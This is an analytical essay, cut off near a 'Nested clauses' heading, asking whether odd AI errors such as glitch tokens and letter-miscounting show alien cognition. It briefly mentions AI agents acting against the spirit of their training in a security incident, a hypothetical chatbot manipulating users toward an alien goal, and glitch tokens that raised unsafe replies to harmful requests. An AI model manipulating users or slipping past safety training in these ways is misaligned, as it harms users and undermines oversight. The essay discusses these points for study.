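# What would count as evidence that machine cognition is alien

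## The inference from odd errors to an alien mind

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes make errors that no person seems to make, and some researchers and writers conclude that these systems think in an alien way. "Alien" here means that a system's cognition differs from human cognition by more than humans differ from one another. A claim that a system is alien must specify whether the difference lies in how the system represents the world, the steps by which it reaches an answer, or the outcomes it steers towards. People who argue about alien machines often mean different kinds of difference, and an error relevant to one kind may be irrelevant to the others.

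GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, made a typical odd error when researchers asked it to count the letters in lists. It was right 97% of the time when the correct answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the correct answer was 29. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures from earlier work by Thomas McCoy's group. An adult who can count to 30 has no such trouble with 29, so GPT-4 may well be doing something other than counting. It is a much bigger step to conclude that the whole system has a mind unlike ours, and McCoy's group has a fairly mundane explanation of the error.

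### How a language model arrives at an answer

A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, applies a small transformation and passes on the result, called its activation. All the activations at one point in the network form a long list of numbers, the network's internal state at that point, which anyone with access to the network can read in full.

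Reading the numbers inside a network does not show what they stand for. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) points out that one can draw any number of arbitrary boundaries through the space of possible states, and that most of them correspond to nothing the network uses. It reserves the word "representation" for a structure that tracks some regularity across many contexts and that the network uses in its computation.

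The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokeniser that cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each number into a list of activations, and later layers adjust that list to the context, so "bat" may lose its animal associations if "baseball" came up earlier. The network then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Developers later train the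 model further on following instructions, on human ratings of its answers, and on working through problems before answering.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand, so although researchers know the hardware and every multiplication the software performs, as Keller and Eisenmann note, they cannot tell from this what procedure the billions of weights together implement.

McCoy's group reasoned that a system trained to predict likely text should do better when the correct answer is itself likely text, even on tasks where likelihood ought not to matter. In counting letters, for example, it should be more accurate when the answer is 30 than when it is 29, because 30 presumably appears more often in ordinary text. In decoding a simple cipher, GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. The group derived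 its prediction from the training objective alone, without assuming that the model had alien thoughts.

A system's competence, meaning what it can do under suitable conditions, may differ from its performance on a given test. Someone who can multiply 17 by 24 will fail if the answer is due in one second, because the time limit is a performance constraint that keeps the ability from showing. Ku and colleagues apply the distinction to language models, whose failures may come from the phrasing of a question or the method of scoring. The distinction also applies to the counting case, since a person who gets one glance at a crowd will also say "thirty" more readily than "twenty-nine". We cannot tell from the two percentages whether GPT-4 lacked the ability to count or the conditions for it.

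### Three ways to be alien

Cognitive scientists have a standard way to separate such questions. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that one can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution looks like. Marr's example was the cash register. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order their items are rung up in, and addition meets that expectation. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses to reach a solution. The implementation level concerns the physical machinery. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, illustrates the implementation level with Python code on a MacBook, C++ code on a PC, and a person sorting index cards by hand.

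Every computer differs from a brain in implementation, so calling AI alien on that ground alone is accurate but not very interesting. The claims worth debating are about more than implementation.

An alien representation is an internal state that stands for something, that the system uses to produce its output, and that divides up the world in a way outside the human range. An electronic nose might have one. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the device registers a smell as the combined response of an array of gas sensors over time. A network trained on those signals could come to rely on distinctions that people can't smell and have no word for.

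An algorithm is alien if the steps it takes from input to output fall outside the range of human methods. A conventional chess program that checks millions of positions before each move uses an alien algorithm, although its goal of checkmate is the same as a human player's.

An alien goal is an outcome, foreign to human motivation, that a system steers towards in different situations and by different means. An example would be a chatbot that tries to make its users type as many exclamation marks as possible, flattering one user, provoking the next, and finding a new method whenever the old one stops working. A single strange reply would not show that a system has such a goal. The training objective would not show it either, because the trained system may steer towards something other than what its developers optimised for, or towards nothing much.

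None of these entails another. Two calculators can use different algorithms, one multiplying by the column method taught in school and the other by repeated addition, and still share the goal of getting the correct product, in the thin sense in which a calculator has a goal at all. Two machines can also use different representations, one decimal and the other binary, while both follow the same algorithm of adding column by column and carrying. Reversing one sign in the chess program, so that it chooses the positions it used to avoid, would make it play to lose without changing how it represents the board or searches for moves.

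An argument that infers strange concepts from a machine's strange mistakes, and then strange desires from those concepts, therefore needs separate support for each step.

### Who calls AI alien

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), focuses mainly on AI's origin and abilities. He describes AI as "grown more than designed", because developers produce it by repeating one simple optimisation step on a vast amount of computing power. He argues that the resulting intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence, and that it can be very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything, as long as it surpasses them at enough things. These points alone don't make a system alien in any of the senses above, since a pocket calculator also has an inhuman origin and uneven abilities.

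On goals, Pachocki warns that because machine intelligence comes from a different process, no one can assume that it holds to human principles by default or generalises from them as a person would. The essay's example is a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what their training had taught them. A person who had absorbed the principle behind the rule would probably have avoided those actions too, though plenty of people keep the letter of a rule and break its spirit. Pachocki does not claim that the machines' values are alien, only that their likeness to ours can't be assumed.

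Pierucci and colleagues classify Pachocki's use of "alien" under capability and list it alongside several others. One is the hypothesis that the network underneath a chatbot is an agent that only playacts the friendly assistant, with a psychology and goals that could be "alien or inscrutable". Another concerns scientific ideas that people would be unlikely to come up with but could understand once written down. Their own, more radical proposal is that a language model might use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. Such a representation would be alien in the fullest sense, but they treat whether any trained model has one as an open empirical question.

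The most direct inference from odd behaviour comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. A page of the book's online supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, lists examples. Language models left to converse with one another drift into gibberish. GPT-5 writes bad prose that other models rate as delightful. Chatbots have reported having hunger pangs and taking a holiday with an ex-wife. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing the game Minecraft, repeatedly walled other players into a small box to "protect" them. The page also cites SolidGoldMagikarp, a glitch token, which is a token that rarely appeared in a model's training data and that triggers erratic output. Yudkowsky and Soares infer "strikingly inhuman psychologies" from these examples, and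 count strange drives as a special case of such psychologies.

*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* gives a second argument, which does not depend on errors. It imagines an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. She does not get drunk herself, and her predictions would suffer if she did. Likewise, predicting millions of writers is a different task from being any one of them. This is a fair reason not to infer a model's inner workings from its human-sounding text, but it is much weaker support for the conclusion that those workings are not very human-like. The actress is a person with ordinary concepts, and she needs a good grasp of what drunks notice and care about to predict them. Keller and Eisenmann make a related point about training objectives: evolution selected for little more than survival and reproduction, yet it produced territories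 and social bonds. We can therefore infer little about a model's internal organisation from the fact that it learned by predicting text.

People on online AI safety forums make a similar argument from adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model answer wrongly, often through a change that people do not notice. They reason that if an invisible change to a photograph can turn "cat" into something else, the model must rely on features that people do not use, and so it has an "alien concept" of a cat even though it labels ordinary cats correctly. One reader objected that the fault might lie in something closer to perception than to concepts. That would still be a difference from humans, but a shallower one that engineers could perhaps repair.

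Others in these debates think that language models work with meanings close to ours. They cite dozens of studies that match the models' internal states with recordings of human brains processing language. Some call the models extremely human, arguing that a network trained on human writing is in effect a distillation of human thought. The usual reply is that the recordings cover the brain's language areas, not cognition as a whole, and that two systems can encode information in statistically similar ways without having the same concepts.

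Published work gives the human-like view some support. When researchers asked GPT-3 how similar musical tones are, its ratings fell as the tones moved apart and rose again at the octave, as human ratings do. GPT-4's ratings of colours reproduced the colour wheel. Some errors that look inhuman also have human counterparts. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, may mix up the features of several objects, for example by reporting a red circle when shown a red square and a blue circle. Ku and colleagues note that people make the same kind of mistake in tests of visual memory. Keller and Eisenmann grant that the models differ from people in senses, training and hardware, but still see "striking similarities" in capabilities, representations and processing.

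Agreement with people can mislead as easily as disagreement. Human writing is full of remarks about colours and tones, so a model trained on it could give human-like ratings of them whatever its internal states were like. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the study of people. Psychologists had long taken certain human behaviours as evidence that the mind works by manipulating symbols, but that evidence became much weaker once neural networks without built-in symbols behaved similarly.

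### What an odd error is worth

Both camps, then, are reading internal facts off behaviour, and both need a way to say how much a given behaviour counts for. Probability theory has one. An observation favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more probable under the first than under the second. The quotient of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and it fixes how far the odds should move:

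odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(error if alien) / P(error if human-like)

"Alien" has to refer to one of the claims above, such as the one about representations. "Human-like" then means that the system falls within the range of human variation in that respect.

The strength of an odd error as evidence depends on how much more likely an alien mind is to make it than a human-like one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts at even odds and then learns of an error that has a probability of 0.6 if the mind is alien and 0.5 if it is human-like. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.2, so the odds become 1.2 to 1 and the probability of an alien mind rises from 50% to about 55%. If a different error has a probability of 0.6 for an alien mind but only 0.05 for a human-like one, the ratio is 12 and the probability of an alien mind rises to about 92%. The two errors may look equally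 bizarre, and an alien mind would make them equally often, but the second is stronger evidence because a human-like mind would rarely make it.

An odd error is evidence of an alien mind only if it is more probable for an alien system than for a human-like one. The second probability should be estimated for a system that is human-like in the respect at issue and has the same training, input and test as the model. People tend to ask instead whether a human being would make the error, but no human being learned to speak by predicting trillions of tokens. When a chatbot reports hunger pangs, for example, the ratio of the two probabilities is probably close to 1, because people write about hunger constantly and a model trained on their text will sometimes produce such a sentence whether its concepts are ordinary or strange.

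The same error can be stronger evidence for one claim than for another. GPT-4's trouble with 29 could be weak evidence about its algorithm, since GPT-4 may be doing something like estimating where a careful person would count. But the error is almost no evidence about what, if anything, GPT-4 steers towards.

A long list of weak cases could in principle add up to a strong one. Ten independent errors with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would move even odds to about 86%. But independence is hard to achieve. If all ten errors come from a single quirk in how the model receives text, they count for roughly as much as one. And someone who picks the strangest outputs from an enormous number of conversations will fill a list whichever hypothesis is true.

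To apply the test, those who say the mind is alien must also say which errors their hypothesis makes probable and which it makes improbable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three AI researchers who replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, object that its theory is unfalsifiable in practice. Where that objection holds, we can't say how probable an error would be if the mind were alien, so we can't calculate the ratio, and even a very odd error isn't evidence either way.

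For most of the errors on such lists, however, the problem is the second number, the probability that a human-like system would make the same error. It stays high as long as an unfamiliar input or an unfair test could have produced the error in such a system, or as long as people differ from one another as much as the machine differs from them.

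## Errors caused by unfamiliar inputs

Suppose someone miswires the 7 key of a pocket calculator so that it sends the signal for 1. The calculator will then show 2 as the sum of 7 and 7. It still adds the signals it receives correctly, but a person who saw only the sums might think it used a strange arithmetic. Neural networks can go wrong in a similar way. Training fits them to a range of inputs that occur with certain frequencies, which researchers call the training distribution. An input outside that range, or in an awkward form, can lead to a bizarre answer even if everything after the first step runs as usual. Such an error is an input artefact, meaning that it comes from how inputs are encoded or how rarely they occurred in training.

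### Tokens that a model hardly met

The best-known input artefacts in language models were found by accident. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) were sorting the tokens of OpenAI's GPT models into clusters when a few strings that looked nothing like words kept appearing, including SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan and cloneembedreportprint. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat these strings, it repeated SolidGoldMagikarp as "distribute" and TheNitromeFan as "182". An older model, a version of GPT-3, answered StreamerBot with "You're a jerk" and guiActiveUn with "You are a banana". It answered petertodd by spelling out, letter by letter, that nothing is fair in this world of madness.

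Rumbelow and Watkins then repeated the request for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. After a second round with ChatGPT, 374 problem tokens remained. Of these, 241 were fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT returned as "sovereignty", an understandable error because the fragment hardly occurs anywhere else. The other 133 or so were stranger, and they came from how developers build a vocabulary.

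Before training a language model, developers run a program over a large body of text to choose the model's tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from the smallest units of text, joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Any string common in that text gets its own token. The model then trains on a different and usually cleaner body of text, in which some of those strings hardly occur.

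Reddit has a forum called r/counting, whose members count upwards by posting one number at a time. The most devoted have each posted tens or hundreds of thousands of numbers. Commenters on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recognised SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan and several other tokens as names from the r/counting leaderboard. Presumably the names appeared often enough in the text used to create the tokens to become tokens themselves, and the developers later filtered out comments that contained only a number. Other useless tokens are left over from the procedure that joins shorter tokens into longer ones. It created TheNitrome (token 42,089) as a step towards TheNitromeFan (token 42,090), and TheNitrome hardly ever occurs without "Fan" after it.

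The network represents each token with a vector, a list of numbers that starts out random. In a typical model, training adjusts a token's vector only when the token occurs in the text, so the vector of a token that never occurs stays close to its random starting values. If the developers use weight decay, which reduces all weights slightly at every step, the vector shrinks towards zero instead.

When a user types SolidGoldMagikarp, the network looks up a vector that never acquired a meaning in training. The later layers perform the same operations on it as on any other token. A normal token's vector contains the information they need to copy the word, but this one doesn't, and its values are unlike any they were trained to handle. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) compared activations for glitch tokens and normal tokens in Mistral-7B, a small open model. The gap was larger in the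 deeper layers, so the disturbance grew between input and output.

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested missing training only as a possible, partial explanation. Land and Bartolo (2024) provided better support for it in *Fishing for Magikarp*. Their method scans a model's weights for token vectors that show signs of missing training, such as an unusually small size, then tests each candidate token by asking the model to repeat it. If missing training is the cause, a model whose vocabulary comes from its own training data should have few such tokens. GPT-NeoX, whose vocabulary was built from its training data, had 10, while GPT-J, an open model that used GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on other text, had 200.

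This explanation doesn't depend on what concepts the network has. A network with thoroughly human concepts would have the same untrained row in its embedding table if it had the same vocabulary and training text. The failure to repeat SolidGoldMagikarp is therefore about as probable for a human-like system as for an alien one. Although Yudkowsky and Soares include it in their list, it should barely change our estimate of whether machine cognition is alien.

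Newer models have glitch tokens too. Fan and colleagues report that a 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 repeated "Azalera" as "saysay" and gave the length of "ennettuna" as 2. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested the entire vocabularies of ten open models, several of them from 2026, and classed between 12% and 20% of the tokens as glitches. The share in GPT-J was under half a per cent, but the two counts aren't comparable. Tang and colleagues count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or state its length, and in 15% to 29% of cases the model got only the length wrong.

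Only scattered reports exist for closed models. Tang and colleagues cite one in which GPT-5, asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", answered with what seems to be the Malayalam word for "people". The model had apparently learned some of the token's meaning in training, but not enough to copy it.

Tang and colleagues also list Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, but its glitch involves no rare token. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Hruss (2026) sent the model "see the below" followed by a dash and got back text that read as if another user had written it. Hruss suggests that the model treated the message as an unfinished document and continued it, as language models do before developers train them to hold conversations.

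Tests in *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"* (2026), a post on the hobby blog Austin's Nerdy Things, support this, though the blogger left most of the work to Claude itself. Given only three hyphens, a mark that opens many text files, Opus 5 wrote a whole document in 7 to 10 of 12 runs. Given two hyphens, which have no such use, it sensibly replied that the message looked empty. After the blogger added a line saying that a user was chatting with the model through a messaging interface, three hyphens produced no documents in 24 runs. Hyphens are very common characters, but Opus 5 had presumably seldom seen a chat message with nothing else in it.

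### Letters inside tokens

Language models were long notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) traces the failure to the fact that a model never receives the word as letters. One tokeniser might split it into "str", "aw" and "berry". The network then receives three identification numbers and looks up a vector for each. The number for "berry" doesn't reveal that the token contains two r's. To answer correctly, the network must have learned from its training text that "str" has one r, "aw" none and "berry" two, and must then add these counts. People are in much the same position with a word they have only heard, which they may use correctly for years without knowing whether it has one r or two.

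In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models how many characters various words contain. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models were right 97.7% of the time for English words that fit into one token and 46.2% of the time for words that fill six or more. Length could explain this gap, because words with more tokens are also longer, and anyone finds longer words harder to count. But Larni and colleagues also tested random strings of the same lengths. Across their tasks, results for English and random strings differed significantly in 25 conditions, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them.

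Language models can process the letters in gibberish more accurately than those in real words because tokenisers have few tokens for gibberish and cut it into smaller pieces. Gibberish averages 1.9 characters per token, against 3.2 for English, so each token combines fewer letters into a single unit. A person would be expected to do better with real words, because they can at least remember how those are spelled.

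If models miscount letters because tokens hide them, showing the letters individually should help. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the open model Llama-3.1-8B the same text one character at a time. Without any retraining, it counted letters more accurately than with its normal tokens, even though training had accustomed it to larger pieces of text.

Models that reason before they answer can do something similar for themselves by writing a word out letter by letter, which makes each letter a separate token in their input. This can be laborious. A transcript in *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) shows a model counting eight letters in "strawberry", then nine, then ten, and expressing doubt about each result before settling on the correct answer, ten. In the tests by Larni and colleagues, models that reasoned answered correctly for about 75% of the English words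 with six or more tokens.

By November 2025 the leading chatbots correctly counted the r's in "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports signs that developers had trained them on this question, since GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still got small variants wrong, such as a misspelling with an extra r. The evidence is a few screenshots, which show that these errors happened but not how often. If the models were trained on the question, their correct answers are weak evidence that they can count, just as their earlier wrong answers were weak evidence about their minds.

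### Skewed training data

An undamaged input can also be unfamiliar if the training data contained nothing like it. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People tend to classify such pictures by their outline. A standard network trained on ImageNet photographs assigned 64% probability to Indian elephant, 26% to indri (a kind of lemur) and 10% to black swan, leaving almost none for cat.

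The network's errors may come from its training data rather than from an alien concept of a cat. In ordinary photographs, whatever has the outline of a cat also has the fur of one, so a network that learns to recognise fur will label them about as well as one that learns the outline. Nothing in the data favours the clue that people prefer (training data can leave a goal ambiguous in the same way). When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network of the same design on restyled images, in which texture was no longer a reliable guide to the object, it learned to go by shape.

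Some strings of text are far more common than others. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 on a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". A program that shifted each letter back would decode a sensible sentence and a jumble of words equally well, but GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the probable messages and 13% of the improbable ones.

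This is the pattern we would expect from a system that applies the rule imperfectly and fills the gaps with likely text. People do the same with bad handwriting. They can read "see you at noon" off a smudged note more reliably than four random words, and nobody considers this a defect in their thinking. Oddly, GPT-4 relied on likelihood even when the message was perfectly legible, which a careful person with a pencil would not need to do.

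In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same group tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did much better than GPT-4 on both, but a gap between probable and improbable answers remained. o1 also used more tokens on improbable answers, another sign that they were harder for it. These results are two years old, and today's models may be less affected.

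### The repair test

These cases suggest that before drawing any conclusion about minds from an odd error, researchers should change only the encoding of the input, or only the training data, and see whether the error disappears.

The encoding of a text can be changed because many different token sequences stand for the same text. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) argue in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* that if a model gives different answers to two token sequences for the same text, the difference must come from how the text was split, since the text and the model are the same.

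Tang and colleagues applied this idea on a large scale. When they asked a model about "fortawesome", it described a game about building forts, but when they added a space after "fort", it correctly described a library of icons. Their method gets the better answer without adding the space. For each glitch token, it tries other ways to split the same string into tokens and keeps the one that works best on a set of trial questions, without changing the model. On separate test questions, this fixed 85% of the glitch tokens across the ten models.

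Because the search picks the best of several candidates, the 85% shows that a good encoding usually exists, not that any change would work. Undoing the last join used to build the token fixed 38% to 44% of cases on the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it, and feeding in single characters fixed about half. They also tested five models on more practical tasks, such as answering questions about a name or copying a string, where the new splits raised accuracy from 45% to 68% but left many errors unexplained.

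For the tokens it fixes, the repair establishes that the model already had the competence and that the encoding kept it from showing in the model's performance. Behaviour alone could not have settled this.

Unfamiliar inputs can cause even errors that seem to reflect a model's values. When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe replies to 23% of them. When the same requests were split into tokens differently, the figure fell to 6%. Most of the unsafe replies therefore went away without any change to the models, though someone who had seen only those replies might have suspected the models of bad intentions.

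A repair that alters the model is harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues fixed 87% of the glitch tokens in their own tests by adding small trained components to the network. Training can add an ability the model lacked, so we can't tell from the repair whether the original model had it.

The same caution applies to the restyled images. Geirhos and colleagues showed that the preference for texture came from the photographs and that networks of this design don't have to have it. This doesn't show that the first network was human-like, because it did go by texture, and if people never do so to the same extent, its representations differed from ours in that respect. Adversarial images again raise the question of whether relying on texture is a mistake or whether texture is a good clue that people neglect.

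For the cipher, a clean test would train a model on text in which improbable messages are as common as probable ones. OpenAI gave o1 its additional training for another purpose, so the gap that remained does not show that balanced training would fail. If an error persisted despite both balanced training and every reasonable encoding, unfamiliar inputs could not explain it, and it would deserve much more attention.

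### Trigger and reaction

An untrained vector explains why GPT-3 could not repeat the unfamiliar string guiActiveUn, but the model's actual reply, "You are a banana", needs a separate explanation.

A later reviewer of Rumbelow and Watkins's post argued that a person who comes across an unknown written symbol does not respond with an outburst about a world of madness. Most English readers shown a page of Georgian script would say that they can't read it. The reviewer admitted that the comparison might be unfair, since people can break a strange symbol into lines and curves and even copy it, whereas a token reaches the model as a single indivisible item. Another reader proposed a closer parallel, a person with an extra eye that faces the inside of the skull and has never sent a signal until researchers shine a light on it. It is hard to say what such a person would report. But the reviewer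 noted that some people born deaf or blind had gained hearing or sight later in life, and they did not start talking about unrelated things.

However, people do not always notice that an input is unfamiliar. In 1980 the psychologist Peter Thompson took a photograph of Margaret Thatcher, cut out the eyes and mouth, and pasted them back upside down. The result looks grotesque the right way up, but when the whole picture is upside down, most people confidently mistake it for a fairly normal smiling face. They see the error when the picture is turned the right way up, and no one concludes from it that people have an alien concept of a face.

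People admit ignorance when shown Georgian script but not when shown an upside-down photograph, and the obvious difference is that only the script seems unfamiliar to them. A system that can't detect when an input is unfamiliar would probably produce confident nonsense, whether or not it was human-like in other ways.

Language models seem to have at least part of such a signal. Fan and colleagues describe earlier work in which a simple classifier could pick out glitch tokens from a model's activations with considerable accuracy, and other work in which glitch tokens made a model's predictions of the next token more uncertain. The confidence of "You are a banana" may therefore lie mainly in the wording. GPT-3 gave varying answers to an identical request at a setting that should always select the most probable token, so Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that several replies were almost equally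 probable. The model still has to select a token, and once the reply begins with "You are", the rest has to fit, which produces a grammatical sentence that sounds confident.

Researchers can find traces of unfamiliarity in the models from outside, but this doesn't show that the models represent unfamiliarity, which would require them to use the signal themselves. Some replies suggest that the models occasionally did use such traces. GPT-3's responses to the weird tokens included "I don't understand" and "I can't hear you". One LessWrong reader asked ChatGPT for the meaning of an anomalous Japanese token, and it replied that the question lacked information. When the reader told it to repeat the question, it answered "What is?", as though the last word were missing. A person on a bad telephone line might have said the same. Replies like these attract less attention than the bananas, so collections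 of glitches probably understate how common they are.

Their training text may explain why models did not react this way more often. People who write a reply have nearly always been able to read the message they are answering, so a model that learns to predict such text has few chances to learn to respond to something illegible with "I don't know that word." One could test this conjecture by training a model to admit ignorance for some of its glitch tokens and then trying it on the others. If the admission carried over, the model must already have had a usable signal of unfamiliarity and lacked only the habit of reporting it. If it did not, the reaction would be modest evidence that the model's algorithm differs from a human reader's in having no step that checks whether a word is familiar before answering.

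## Errors caused by unfair tests

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, concludes that babies know about gravity but drop their favourite toys because they cannot yet control their hands well. When psychologists showed infants of about four and a half months a kind of puppet show in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

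The infants' mistake comes from the test rather than the input, since nothing about the toys was unfamiliar. Watching infants handle toys measures their knowledge and their motor control together, so a failure can come from either. Staring takes much less coordination, so it is a better measure of what they know. Two systems with the same competence can therefore perform differently if only one faces a constraint. Other failures do reflect missing competence. For example, a person who speaks only English can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, however the test is changed.

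Developmental psychologists routinely check for such constraints, and Firestone complains that people who compare humans with machines rarely do. The scoring system Brain-Score rates networks by how closely their behaviour and internal activity match human measurements. Firestone points out that a small child would almost certainly get a low score for behaviour, despite having a human brain.

### Three rules for a fair comparison

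Firestone's first rule is to give machines the same limits as humans. AI systems now beat the best players at complex video games, often with moves that experts find baffling. Many of these systems see the whole map at once and react faster than any human can. A person with the same advantages might make the same moves, so the system should play with a human's view and reaction time before anyone calls its strategy alien.

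The second rule is to limit humans like machines. Many image networks have to answer from a fixed list of labels, which may include "crossword puzzle" and "meatloaf" but not "some grey bars that look a bit like a crossword". They also rank the whole list, and researchers often count an answer as correct if it is among the top few, whereas people usually give only one. Shown a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, many networks answer "golf ball" and people answer "teapot". Firestone suspects that people who had to give several answers would put "golf ball" high on their lists too. Two visitors looking at Michelangelo's *David* might say "man" and "marble" without seeing different things. (Firestone's evidence for these two rules comes mostly from experiments with adversarial images, some of which showed the images to people.)

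The third rule is to fit the task to each side when no single test is fair to both. Psychologists who study how animals and people learn from rewards give rodents water, children stickers and adults money. Giving rodents money would treat them the same as adults, but it would not show how rodents learn.

This rule settled a dispute about image recognition. Shimon Ullman and colleagues showed people small patches cut from photographs. People could recognise an aeroplane from a patch showing its cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the patch was slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually. Ullman's group concluded that people, unlike networks, recognise objects by discrete features, which the group called "atoms of recognition".

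But the group had chosen the patches by testing which ones people could only just recognise. This favoured a sharp drop in people's accuracy, and there was no reason for a network's accuracy to collapse at the same place. When Christina Funke and colleagues repeated the experiment with patches chosen by testing a network, the network's accuracy fell just as sharply.

The contrast between a sharp and a gradual decline is therefore not evidence of an alien algorithm. But the networks needed different patches, which suggests that they rely on different features. That could still be a difference in representation, though Firestone considers it a much less important difference and compares it to a child's preference for stickers over money.

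### What a question demands

Language models have no hands to fumble with, so it is less obvious what could keep them from showing what they know. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe three "auxiliary factors", meaning causes of failure that lie outside the ability under test. They are extra demands of the task, limits on how much a model can compute before it answers, and interference between mechanisms inside the network. Researchers who ignore these factors will take every failure for a missing ability. (The paper also criticises mechanistic chauvinism, the habit of dismissing an ability because it works differently from ours.)

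Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can tell "Rachelle had bought that chair" from "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The researcher could ask the model which sentence is more correct, or measure the probability it assigns to each. Asking also requires the model to understand the question and connect it with the right sentence. A four-year-old who speaks well might fail a written grammar exam for similar reasons.

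Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared reading a model's probabilities with asking it questions. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, on 650 sentence pairs from a standard collection and on a second set, putting each question in both orders. Reading the probabilities generally gave higher accuracy than asking, and the gap tended to be wider for smaller models. The link between size and gap was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). If size made no difference, a link at least this strong would turn up about 1 time in 20.

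Hu and Frank found clearer links on two other tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and solving number puzzles. For the puzzles, they compared choosing an answer from a list with producing one. The puzzle result is less convincing, because a model that understands nothing will sometimes choose the right answer by luck but will hardly ever produce it that way. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing gives 50% with either method. The link was not significant on a fourth task, which used trick questions that invite a wrong first answer.

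The way a model is tested can reverse the verdict on how human it is. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked three language models to judge sentences and reported low accuracy and a bias towards answering yes. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, arranged the same material in pairs and compared the probabilities that models gave to each sentence. The models then scored at or near the maximum on most constructions, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). The exception was sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, on which people also do little better than chance. The more strongly a model favoured a sentence over its partner, the more people accepted it, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 for two versions of GPT-3.5.

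This method needs paired sentences because probability also depends on a sentence's length, its meaning and how common its words are. A clumsy short sentence can therefore be more probable than a correct long one. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) tested this with 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, and found that probability separated correct from incorrect sentences poorly when the sentences were not paired.

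Reading probabilities isn't always the fairer test, though. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 recent open models on emphasis. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. Across 282 such pairs, every model gave the better sentence the higher probability more often than chance. Asking small models which sentence was better worked less well than reading their probabilities, as in Hu and Frank's study. But for the three largest models of the Gemma 4 family, asking worked far better.

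Pasternak suggests that models rarely emphasise words unprompted, so both sentences are improbable and the difference between them is harder to detect. To test this, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random symbols, which models are even less likely to write. The accuracy of the probabilities then fell by a larger proportion than the accuracy of the answers, as the explanation predicts. A method that is fair for one model or kind of sentence can be unfair for another.

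### Nested clauses

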